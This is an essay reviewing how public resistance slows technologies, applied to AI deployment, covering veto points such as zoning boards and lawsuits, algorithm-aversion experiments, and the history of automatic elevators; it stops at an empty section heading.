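# Public resistance as a brake on deploying capable AI, and its limits

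## What it means for the public to slow a technology

Public resistance to a technology means that people who neither build nor sell it refuse to use it, or organize to stop or restrict it. Examples include passengers who won't board a driverless taxi and residents who pack a town hall to keep out a data center. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are the usual precedents, because many countries restricted them even though they worked. The current case is artificial intelligence, particularly the American campaign against the data centers that run it.

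Public resistance matters to forecasters because any forecast of what AI will do to jobs or medicine depends on an assumption, often unstated, about whether people will allow its use. A model that reads scans better than a radiologist changes little in a hospital whose regulator, staff or patients reject it.

Public opinion could move either way. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes a public that comes to depend on AI systems and so opposes restraint, but allows that job losses or malicious misuse could lead people to support it. Others doubt that opinion matters at all. Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy", has argued that the future of AI is already written. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, disagrees, arguing in *Technocalvinism* that people can still steer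 which technologies come first. The record of past resistance is relevant to this dispute but does not clearly support either side.

The effect of public resistance depends on its target as well as its strength. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that vague talk of "AI" feeds a moral panic, which technology companies help to stoke and which draws attention away from real harms. If that is right, even strong resistance could hold up a good deal of useful technology and very little of the dangerous kind.

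### The terms

Development means building a more capable system, as when a company trains a new language model, while deployment means putting a system to use, as when an insurer uses a model to review claims. People mostly encounter a technology once it is deployed, so most resistance is to deployment.

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a project, such as a zoning board that must approve a data center. Displacement occurs when a blocked activity moves to another place, operator or form. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Arkansas, where an algorithm had sharply cut Medicaid patients' hours of home care. The patients sued and won, and in 2019 the state replaced the algorithm with a different automated tool.

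Counterfactual delay is how much later a technology reached a given level of use than it would have without the resistance. For example, medical ethics rules make it rare for researchers to run challenge trials, in which they deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner, and that difference is the counterfactual delay.

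### From opinion to delay

Public opposition can delay a technology only if it reaches someone with the power to block it, and the ways it can reach them differ a good deal in what they can stop.

The simplest way for the public to slow a technology is for individuals to refuse to use it. This takes no organizing and can make a consumer product fail. But people can refuse only if they have a choice, and the Medicaid patients in Arkansas had none, because the state scored them whether or not they agreed.

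Organized workers can keep an employer from using a tool, or set terms for its use, as long as the employer depends on their labor. Hollywood's writers struck from May to September 2023 and won a contract that included protections on AI. The contract binds the studios but not the companies that train the models.

Local officials can stop a building by denying permits or changing zoning. These decisions are often the easiest for opponents to influence, because only a handful of officials make them and those officials live among the opponents. In Peculiar, Missouri, residents learned in early 2024 of a proposed $1.5 billion data center. That October, the town's Board of Aldermen voted to remove data centers from its permitted land uses, which ended the project in Peculiar but did not restrict data centers in other towns.

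Legislation can stop a use across a whole city, state or country, either indefinitely or through a moratorium, a legal pause that usually lasts a fixed time. It is also the most direct way to affect development, since a legislature could forbid companies to train certain systems. But laws take time to pass, and a later majority can undo them. Elections act less directly, by changing who holds the veto points, while a ballot measure lets voters decide for themselves. Voters do not always side with the resisters. San Francisco's supervisors banned city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, but in 2024 the city's voters loosened oversight of police surveillance tools.

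Lawsuits can stop a particular practice by a particular defendant, usually after it has harmed someone. Houston's teachers' federation sued in 2014 over a proprietary formula that the school district used to evaluate teachers. In 2017 the district agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not challenge. A practice may continue for years even after a successful lawsuit. Idaho settled a suit over its Medicaid budget formula in 2017 and agreed to replace it, but in March 2025 a court found the state's health department in contempt over the delays.

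Finally, a company may back down because it fears for its reputation. Apple announced in August 2021 that it would scan photos on customers' devices for images of child abuse, paused the plan the next month after privacy groups objected, and later cancelled it. No other route is as quick, but the company remains free to change its mind again. It must also be free to yield in the first place. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Google's later cloud contract with the Israeli government has terms that prevent the company from withdrawing service, and years of protest have not ended it. (Google's employees build the technology, so strictly speaking they are not the public, but public-interest groups campaigned alongside them in both disputes.)

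In most of these examples the resisters stopped or changed a deployment. Korzekwa thinks this also slowed development in the case of nuclear power, because an industry that builds fewer plants learns less about building them cheaply. He is very uncertain whether the same would be true of dangerous AI, which a company might be able to develop with little deployment.

### Why delay is hard to measure

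Counterfactual delay is the time between when a technology would have reached some level of use without public resistance and when it actually did. The first date has to be estimated, typically by comparison with a place where people resisted less. The delay also depends on the level of use one picks, because a technology can reach its first customers on schedule but the mass market decades late.

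Cost, technical immaturity and weak demand also slow adoption. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939. There was no campaign against penicillin during those eleven years, but if there had been, people would probably now attribute the whole delay to it.

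These causes also overlap, so one cannot simply add up their effects. Suppose that opponents hold up a data center's permit for three years while the utility works on connecting the site to the grid. If the connection takes four years, the opponents have not delayed the project, but if it takes only one, they have delayed it by two years. Resistance can also contribute to a cause that seems separate from it, as when a plant is too expensive to build because of safety rules that its opponents fought for.

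Records of halted systems are also poor. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated systems that government bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Governments kept no registries of such systems, so the researchers asked experts and ran keyword searches, and they say their list may be incomplete. Official doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, critical media coverage to 24 and legal action to 19, with some cases counted under more than one reason. Protest therefore contributed to at most 26 of the 61, and the counts do not show how often it was decisive.

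Counting announced projects, by contrast, overstates the effect of opposition. Developers often announce projects that they never build, even when nobody opposes them, so any tally of "blocked" projects will include some that would have been dropped anyway. The $1.5 billion in Peculiar was the price of a proposal, and it would be a mistake to count it as investment that the industry lost.

Comparing cases fairly means asking the same four questions of each: what the resistance blocked, for how long, what else explains the delay, and where the activity went. The answers can be awkward even in a small case. Missouri published a new algorithm for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid services before putting it to use. Legal aid groups and an audit found systematic errors, and the state postponed the switch to the new algorithm but had completed it by October 2024. Pi and colleagues put the length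 of this dispute at five years. Some of that time presumably went into repairs that the algorithm needed anyway, so the resistance itself added less than five years of delay. The state ended up using the algorithm for its original purpose, though the public probably got a better system.

### Earlier collections of cases

Several people have tried to establish how often societies hold a technology back. In a 2022 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace disputes a belief she often met among people worried about AI, that slowing a technology down would be radical and unheard of. She lists valuable technologies that she guesses moved much more slowly than they could have for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. Her most striking example is the strep A vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration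 banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. She also objects to treating any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all. That objection seems fair, since a three-year delay may be worth a lot to people who needed the time.

However, the list is weaker evidence about the public than it seems, because regulators stopped the strep A trials and biologists paused their own early work on recombinant DNA.

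AI Impacts later studied cases in more depth in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects situations in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives very large and very rough estimates of the forgone value, including $1 trillion to $10 trillion for covid challenge trials that were not run. A longer list of plausible cases, from airships to human genetic engineering, has yet to be investigated.

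The source of resistance varies in these cases too. AI Impacts' geoengineering case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), attributes the lack of research to opposition from most climate scientists and to environmental groups that campaign against particular experiments. For challenge trials, the immediate obstacle is the ethics review board, although Korzekwa traces today's ethical standards to a public backlash against early trials. He considers the public powerful but hard to predict or steer. His biggest doubt about the cases is how strong the temptation was. Society would gain from a cooler climate or an earlier vaccine, but it is not clear that any one company or government could have captured the gain, and a technology is easier to resist without that incentive. AI companies plainly have the incentive, because they expect to profit from the technology themselves.

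The later essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which draws on the same three investigations, treats them as long pauses that existing institutions achieved without a new world authority. It also touches on displacement, and its example suggests that activity that moves elsewhere may not be done as well there. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before the West did, but those vaccines worked less well because the best medical research was still in the West.

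Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has made the broadest survey, counting about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) covers cases ranging from nuclear-powered aircraft to the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, most of which they gave up. The causes also vary. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, though the limits of batteries seem at least as good an explanation. He grants that motives are often hard to separate, and finds real public pressure or moral concern behind only a few cases. He also noted in 2022 that public aversion, which had helped restraint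 in the past, seemed absent or weaker for AI, an observation that is already out of date.

Pi and colleagues studied AI alone, and looked specifically at challenges from below. They drew 87 candidate cases from an AI incident database, earlier academic studies and the press. They kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and stopped at 43, when new cases had ceased to add new patterns. They sort outcomes into four levels:

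- individual, where the people harmed get money or have a decision reversed
- system, where the operator repairs or abandons the AI system
- structural, where policies or the running of a service change
- minimal or unresolved

A case can reach several levels at once. Sixteen of the 43 cases include abandonment, but that label covers more than clear successes. Arkansas is among the sixteen, and so is Idaho, where the replacement was still incomplete in 2026. Thirteen disputes began and ended within one year, but three of those ended quickly because nothing happened, including the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their largest models for six months.

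Public challenges tend to succeed quickly when the harm has already occurred and the remedy is easy to adopt. When an algorithm marked down nearly 40% of British A-level grades in 2020, the harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and teachers' own assessments were available as a substitute. The government gave way within days. The pause letter had thousands of signatures and wide publicity but did not lead to a pause. It concerned harms that had not yet occurred, and it asked an industry to give up its main line of business.

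An obvious objection to all such collections is that they select for success. Grace, AI Impacts and Maas looked for technologies that somebody had held back. Lists like theirs prove that restraint is possible, but we cannot tell from them how common it is without a matching list of technologies that people opposed but got anyway. Pi and colleagues do include failures, but they worked from public sources and acknowledge that their cases lean towards high-profile disputes.

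Maas replies that the bias runs the other way. Weapons proposals that states dropped are less well known than the weapons they built, and later observers tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This is a good reply for secret weapons programs, but it helps less with public resistance, because campaigns seek attention and leave behind newspaper stories, court filings and votes. The exception is projects that companies never propose because they expect a fight, which nobody has counted.

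## Algorithm aversion: what the experiments show

Refusing to use a technology is the easiest way of holding it back to study in a laboratory. Researchers can pay people for accuracy and see whether they choose a human's judgment or a machine's. Algorithm aversion means choosing the human's judgment even though the algorithm is more accurate. In this research, an algorithm is any fixed rule or formula that turns evidence into a forecast. Most of the experiments used simple statistical models that few people would now call AI.

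Statistical formulas usually predict more accurately than people do. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954, on subjects such as grades and parole violations, and found the formulas more accurate overall. In a later review of 136 studies of health and behavior, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Someone who refuses to use a formula will therefore usually do worse, and psychologists have wanted to know why people refuse anyway.

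### Seeing the model err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In three, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and career success. In the other two, participants ranked American states by how many airline passengers departed from them in 2011, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. The researchers built a statistical model for each task from the same information that participants saw.

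In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. Some made practice forecasts and learned how far off they were, some saw the model's practice forecasts next to the true answers, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, and they could not combine the two. In Study 1, the bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the truth.

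The model predicted more accurately than the participants in every study, but it still made errors. In the practice round of Study 1, it was off by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants. On the airline task, it was off by about 4 ranks, compared with about 8 for the participants.

*An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, two teaching pages that recompute the results from the original data, give the exact number of people who chose the model in Study 1 and in Study 3b, the largest of the five studies.

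| What participants saw before choosing | Study 1 (business school applicants) | Study 3b (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Most people who had not watched the model make forecasts chose to bet on it. In Study 1, watching the model reduced the share who chose it from 64% to 24%, while watching their own mistakes made no detectable difference. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. When only people who saw the model do better are counted, the effect remains in three of the four studies. In the other, Study 3a, it is too weak to rule out chance.

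The drop in Study 3b, from 57% to 43%, is much smaller than in Study 1. The model's error on the airline task was only about half the human error, and perhaps such a large advantage weakens aversion. But Study 3b also recruited participants online, whereas Study 1 used mostly young people at a university laboratory, so the comparison cannot show whether the model's advantage caused the smaller drop.

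In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasts, and the researchers varied the payment rule. Those paid for coming within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target, chose the model less often than the others, apparently because the target made them more confident in themselves. In Study 4, the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts. Seeing the model err still made people less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own judgment cannot be the whole explanation. It may be part of it, because people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

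### Why a mistake costs the algorithm more

The researchers also asked participants to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.0 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance, even though they made larger errors than the model. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who thinks little of choosing a slow detour but may stop trusting a GPS that chooses the same one.

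Inflated expectations explain some of the fall. In Study 3b, control participants guessed that the model would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. People who had seen it work guessed 15. However, expectations of the human fell about as steeply, from 17 states in the control group to 8 among those who had practiced. So people noticed their own mistakes, at least on this measure, but that did not make them switch to the model.

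One reason may be that people default to human judgment and want a strong reason to abandon it. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes another study in which people who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they expected the algorithm to do better. Dietvorst thinks people ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the alternative.

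Beliefs about learning may matter too. Participants rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but rated humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A machine that cannot learn will keep making the same mistake, whereas a person might do better next time. This is a reasonable view of a fixed formula, but it fits badly with AI systems that developers keep retraining.

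### How little control people need

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use a model's forecasts if they could change them even slightly, which suggests that their distrust was not deep. They asked 288 people to predict how real high school students had scored on a standardized math test, and told them that a model's predictions missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts completely.

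A second study, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% at 5 percentiles and 68% at 2. The model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, so a 2-percentile adjustment could not have corrected much of it. Participants with that allowance moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

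In both studies the participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than those who could not. They did better because more of them used the model, even though their adjustments often made its forecasts worse. In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how badly they had done, and then picked a method for ten more. Even so, more than 80% in every condition chose to use the model in some form. In the second round, people who picked the limited adjustment missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, close to the 18.2 of those who left the model alone. Those who adjusted it freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. Since people picked their own method, some of these gaps may reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

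An earlier draft of the paper reports that, in the airline task, the share of people choosing the model rose from 47% to 75% when they could move its forecasts slightly, and to 77% when they could overrule ten of the twenty. But those who could overrule ten forecasts were no more accurate than those who could change nothing. Control reliably got people to use the model, but it improved accuracy more dependably when the researchers limited the size of each change. The draft also included the claim that control makes people more forgiving of errors. The final version omits this claim because participants had seen two alternative methods and their own results before giving their second set of ratings, and either could have changed their minds.

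People want control over forecasts made by other people as well as those made by algorithms. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people an algorithm's forecasts and others a previous participant's. Letting people adjust the forecasts raised the share who accepted the algorithm's from 46% to 69%, and the share who accepted the person's from 21% to 41%. Part of what looks like aversion to algorithms is probably a dislike of handing a decision over to anyone.

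### Preferring the erratic forecaster

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, use nine studies with 4,820 participants to support a different explanation. They propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. People who feel this way will favor a forecaster with a chance of being nearly perfect, even at the risk of a very bad miss.

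People can prefer the worse forecaster if each additional unit of error bothers them less than the last. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 10, while a human is exactly right half the time and off by 22 the other half. The human's average error is 11, so the algorithm is better. Suppose also that displeasure grows with the square root of the error. The algorithm then causes √10, or about 3.2 units of displeasure, every time. The human causes 0 half the time and √22, or about 4.7, the other half, for an average of about 2.3. Someone who reacts to errors this way would prefer the human.

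Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments it describes, participants chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's on tasks of varying unpredictability. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect answer fell as the task became more random. People then turned to their own predictions, even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average.

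If this is right, better technology will not persuade people to accept algorithms where outcomes depend partly on luck, as in investing or much of medicine. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti's conclusion that persuading people in such fields is "not a case of waiting until technology improves". Dietvorst says, though, that people may think a machine-learning system is more likely than a fixed formula to become nearly perfect, because it can improve.

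The explanation does not fit all of the earlier data. In the 2015 airline studies, participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, yet many still chose the human. Airline traffic is fairly predictable from a state's population and airports, so the preference for long shots may matter mainly when the task is close to guesswork, and something else may have led these participants to choose the human.

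### Algorithm appreciation

In most of the experiments in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. They called this effect algorithm appreciation. Many researchers in the late 2010s had taken it for granted that people distrust algorithms. The experiments measured how far each participant moved towards the advice, which was usually an average of earlier participants' guesses, so both descriptions of its source were true.

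Their measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were told "163 pounds" as advice, and guessed again. Someone who first said 143 pounds and then 152 would have a weight of advice of (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 0.45. That was the average among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm. The average was 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people, which would have moved the same person only to 149. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the larger adjustment gave a more accurate guess.

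The effect also held for less numerical questions. When people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave an average weight of 0.37 to an algorithm's advice and 0.21 to advice from other people. When they predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a potential date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues then asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, with a $100 prize to encourage accuracy. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but people had given it about 11 points less.

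One experiment reused the airline task from the 2015 studies, without feedback on performance. Participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate 88% of the time, but over their own estimate only 66% of the time. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but they had more confidence in themselves than in the other participant. An experiment that pits an algorithm against the participant's own judgment therefore measures overconfidence as well as any distrust of algorithms.

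Logg and colleagues found that experts behaved differently from lay people. They asked 301 lay people and 70 US national security professionals four forecasting questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. Lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate than the lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm. The expert sample was small and nearly all male, and it showed resistance to advice in general. Still, doctors and officials often decide whether an algorithm gets used in their own work, so their reluctance could matter more than the public's.

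Algorithm appreciation also has limits. In another experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. They should have relied on it almost entirely, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34.

### When people prefer which

The two bodies of work conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoid an algorithm *after* seeing it err. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in that work mostly chose the model, and that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as if it had found a general dislike of algorithms. The two bodies of work also use different measures. Someone who would never hand a whole decision to a machine may be willing to move halfway towards its estimate, and the adjustment experiments suggest that many people are like this.

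Whether people prefer AI or a human also depends on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that pools 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition fails, people prefer the human.

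The pooled results are consistent with this. People preferred AI by d = 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) where both conditions held, and preferred humans by d = 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63) elsewhere. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.5 puts about 69% of the ratings for the human above the average rating for the AI. So the aversion is real, but a large minority does not share it.

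MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), drawing on the analysis of 93 kinds of decision, reports, for example, that people tend to favor AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, a co-author of the study, attributes the resistance to people wanting to be seen as unique and doubting that a machine can see them that way.

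This helps explain the 2015 results. Participants thought humans were better than the model at treating business school applicants individually, but not at treating states individually, and aversion was stronger with the applicants. People still leaned towards the algorithm when predicting strangers' romantic attraction, which seems awkward for the theory because attraction is so personal. They might feel differently if their own date, diagnosis or job depended on the answer. The British students and Arkansas patients who fought algorithms had that kind of personal stake, but they also had a better reason to object, because the systems had hurt them.

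Qin and colleagues also report that appreciation is stronger in countries with low unemployment, which Lu explains by fear of replacement. If so, AI that destroyed many jobs would also make people less willing to use it. Aversion is stronger in countries with more education and internet use, which counts against the idea that familiarity will reduce it. But both findings compare countries that differ in many other ways, so neither shows what would happen within one country as these conditions changed.

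### Language models and over-reliance

Most people now encounter AI as a chatbot, and the classic experiments are only indirect evidence about chatbots. If anything, people should be less averse to chatbots, because a user can question an answer, ask for another or rewrite it, which gives far more control than adjusting a forecast by two percentiles. A chatbot can also seem to respond to the user's own circumstances, which may weaken the objection that machines treat everyone alike.

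Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people were mildly averse to AI (d = −0.21), but the aversion had shrunk to nearly zero in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. Effects ranged from strong aversion (−2.43) to strong appreciation (1.66), so the average is a poor guide to any particular product. They describe resistance as rapidly evolving and often an artifact of how researchers study it, and note that billions of consumers already use AI daily. *From Tools to Agents* (2025), another meta-analysis, with 287 effect sizes and more than 119,000 people, finds that acceptance depends on how capable an AI is, how broad its expertise is, whether it acts as a tool or an agent, and how human it seems.

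Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of algorithms was stronger in what people said than in what they did, so a favorable survey may overstate how much people use them. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) say that people's responses to interactive agents are still poorly understood and that the research on them is fragmented.

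As aversion fades, the opposite error, over-reliance, becomes more of a concern. This means following a system's advice when the advice is wrong. The experiments above were not designed to detect it, because the algorithm was nearly always better than the participant, so more trust meant more accuracy. But the first adjustment study offers a hint. One group saw the model's forecast before making each of their own and could use it as they liked. Their forecasts were 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. Anchoring on the model helped them because the model was good, but they might well have anchored on a bad model in the same way.

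Some of the advice Logg and colleagues gave participants turned out to be bad. For one question, the advice put the chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016 at 12%, and it happened on December 29. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident wrong one, and anyone who adopted the advice would have scored 1.55. Participants could not have known this in advance. The word "algorithm" made lay people trust advice more across the four questions, but the label did not help them tell which advice deserved that trust. Logg and colleagues cite work from the 1990s in which people preferred the advice of a computerized "expert system" even after seeing it err, which is the opposite of the 2015 result.

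### From the laboratory to politics

These experiments are better evidence about private choices than about public opposition. Each participant chose alone between two forecasters, for small stakes (picking the human in Study 1 cost 40 cents on average), and could not stop anyone else from using the model. A political opponent of AI wants to restrict other people's use as well. Opponents' motives can also be unrelated to accuracy. Someone can rely on a chatbot and still oppose a data center next door, or think a hiring algorithm is accurate but object that nobody can appeal its decisions.

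In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) identify a "softer" form of aversion, a preference for human decision-makers in the abstract, without clear evidence about whether humans or algorithms perform better. This form is closer to political opinion, but it becomes opposition only if people care enough to act on it and can reach a veto point. Experiments that ask people to choose between two forecasters don't test either condition.

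The evidence suggests that individual refusal is a weak brake. If letting people move a forecast by two percentiles persuades about 40% of refusers to use the algorithm, as it did for scores on the math test, a company can overcome much of the aversion by adding an override button, without making the product any safer. Aversion is likely to last longer among professionals who can choose their tools and are confident in their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make clinical predictions, more than half a century after Meehl's review. Habit, cost and poor software could account for some of that delay.

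The finding about visible mistakes is the most likely to carry over to real deployments. People who see a machine fail may abandon it even if it is more accurate than a human on average, so a publicized accident could harm a new technology more than its record justifies. The finding also implies that people will object less to systems whose mistakes they never see, such as an algorithm that a doctor consults out of the patient's sight, an example Dietvorst and colleagues give. They present this as good news because their algorithms were more accurate than people, but it would be harmful if the algorithm were less accurate, since the patient would have no more reason to object.

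## Automatic elevators and telephone exchanges

The automatic elevator is a common example of a machine that worked long before people trusted it. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, told the story on American public radio as a lesson for Google, which was then developing self-driving cars. Engineers had built a driverless elevator by 1900, but passengers hated it and walked out when they saw no operator. In 1945, New York's elevator operators went on strike and brought the city to a halt. Building owners demanded a change, and manufacturers won riders over with advertisements, recorded voices and a big red stop button. By Henn's account, the public took more than 50 years to get comfortable with driverless elevators.

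If that were right, individual refusal would have delayed automatic elevators by half a century. The strike did shut down much of Manhattan, and many riders were wary of automatic elevators in the early 1950s. But the automatic elevator of 1900 could not have served a tall office building, and there is very little evidence that the strike changed owners' minds.

### When elevators could do without operators

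Lee Gray, the historian whom Henn interviewed, gives a more complicated account in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in the trade publication Elevator World. Push-button elevators first appeared in the 1890s, in private houses and then in small apartment buildings. Passengers opened and closed the doors themselves. The car answered only one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait for the trip to end. It also had to travel slowly to stop level with the floor. These limits were acceptable in a family home but not in an office tower during the morning rush.

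Engineers solved two of these problems in the 1920s. Micro-leveling brought a fast car to a stop exactly at the floor. Collective control, which a team at the Otis Elevator Company completed in early 1925, let a car register many calls and pick up everyone going the same way in one sweep. One of the team's patent applications from that year describes a whole bank of elevators running without operators. But Otis also offered a version with an operator, and Gray notes that busy buildings typically did not use the passenger-run version. The passenger-run version still had hand-worked doors, although powered doors were available. Gray suggests that powered doors may have been too crude to be safe without an operator.

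By then the operator of a modern elevator had little left to do. A June 1927 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past describes an operator pushing a button for the floor the passenger calls out, after which the car travels, levels and opens its doors by itself. Crowding was part of the reason passengers did not push the button themselves. An operator could see that the car was full and skip the passengers waiting on the floors below. Automatic systems were designed to do the same by weighing the car, but as late as 1953 the elevator engineer Charles Lerch complained in a patent application that these devices were unsatisfactory, because passengers' weights vary and the mechanisms were hard to maintain.

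Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators*, an engineer's history from Otis, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. He must mean the first modern one, since push-button cars existed in the 1890s. Time's *Goods & Services* column reported Otis's claim that a new system in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois, made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time. An electronic controller favored up trips in the morning and down trips at quitting time, and the system cost only 2½% more to install than operator-run cars.

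Otis had a commercial interest in automatic elevators, but at least one of its own employees had doubted that they could replace operators. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes a patent application that Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, filed in May 1950. Shirley called operatorless elevators "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. He proposed seating the operators at a console in the lobby, where they would watch the cars on closed-circuit television and ask passengers where they were going.

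For tall buildings, the gap between capability and use was at most about 25 years, counting from the 1925 designs, and close to zero counting from 1950. The Depression and the Second World War took up most of the years in between, and few tall buildings went up in that time to put new elevators in.

### What the census shows

The U.S. Census Bureau counted elevator operators every ten years:

| Census year | Elevator operators |
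|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

The number of elevator operators peaked in the 1950 census, five years after the strike. It then fell by about 18% in the 1950s (using the bureau's later classification, which puts the 1950 figure at 94,000) and by more than half in the 1960s. That fits a technology that became practical around 1950 and spread as owners put up new buildings and replaced old equipment. Since the census counted operators rather than elevators, automatic elevators may have been spreading for some years before the number of operators began to fall.

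New York seems to have lost elevator operators faster than the rest of the country. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a reprinted newspaper story, gives the union president's figures of 35,000 operators in the city in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. A union's estimate and a census count are not strictly comparable, but a 71% drop in 13 years is too large to dismiss easily. I expect this is the best evidence for the popular story, since it suggests that New York's building owners had some special reason to get rid of operators. That reason could have been the strike, the city's wages, or its large stock of busy office buildings.

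### The strike, wages and the law

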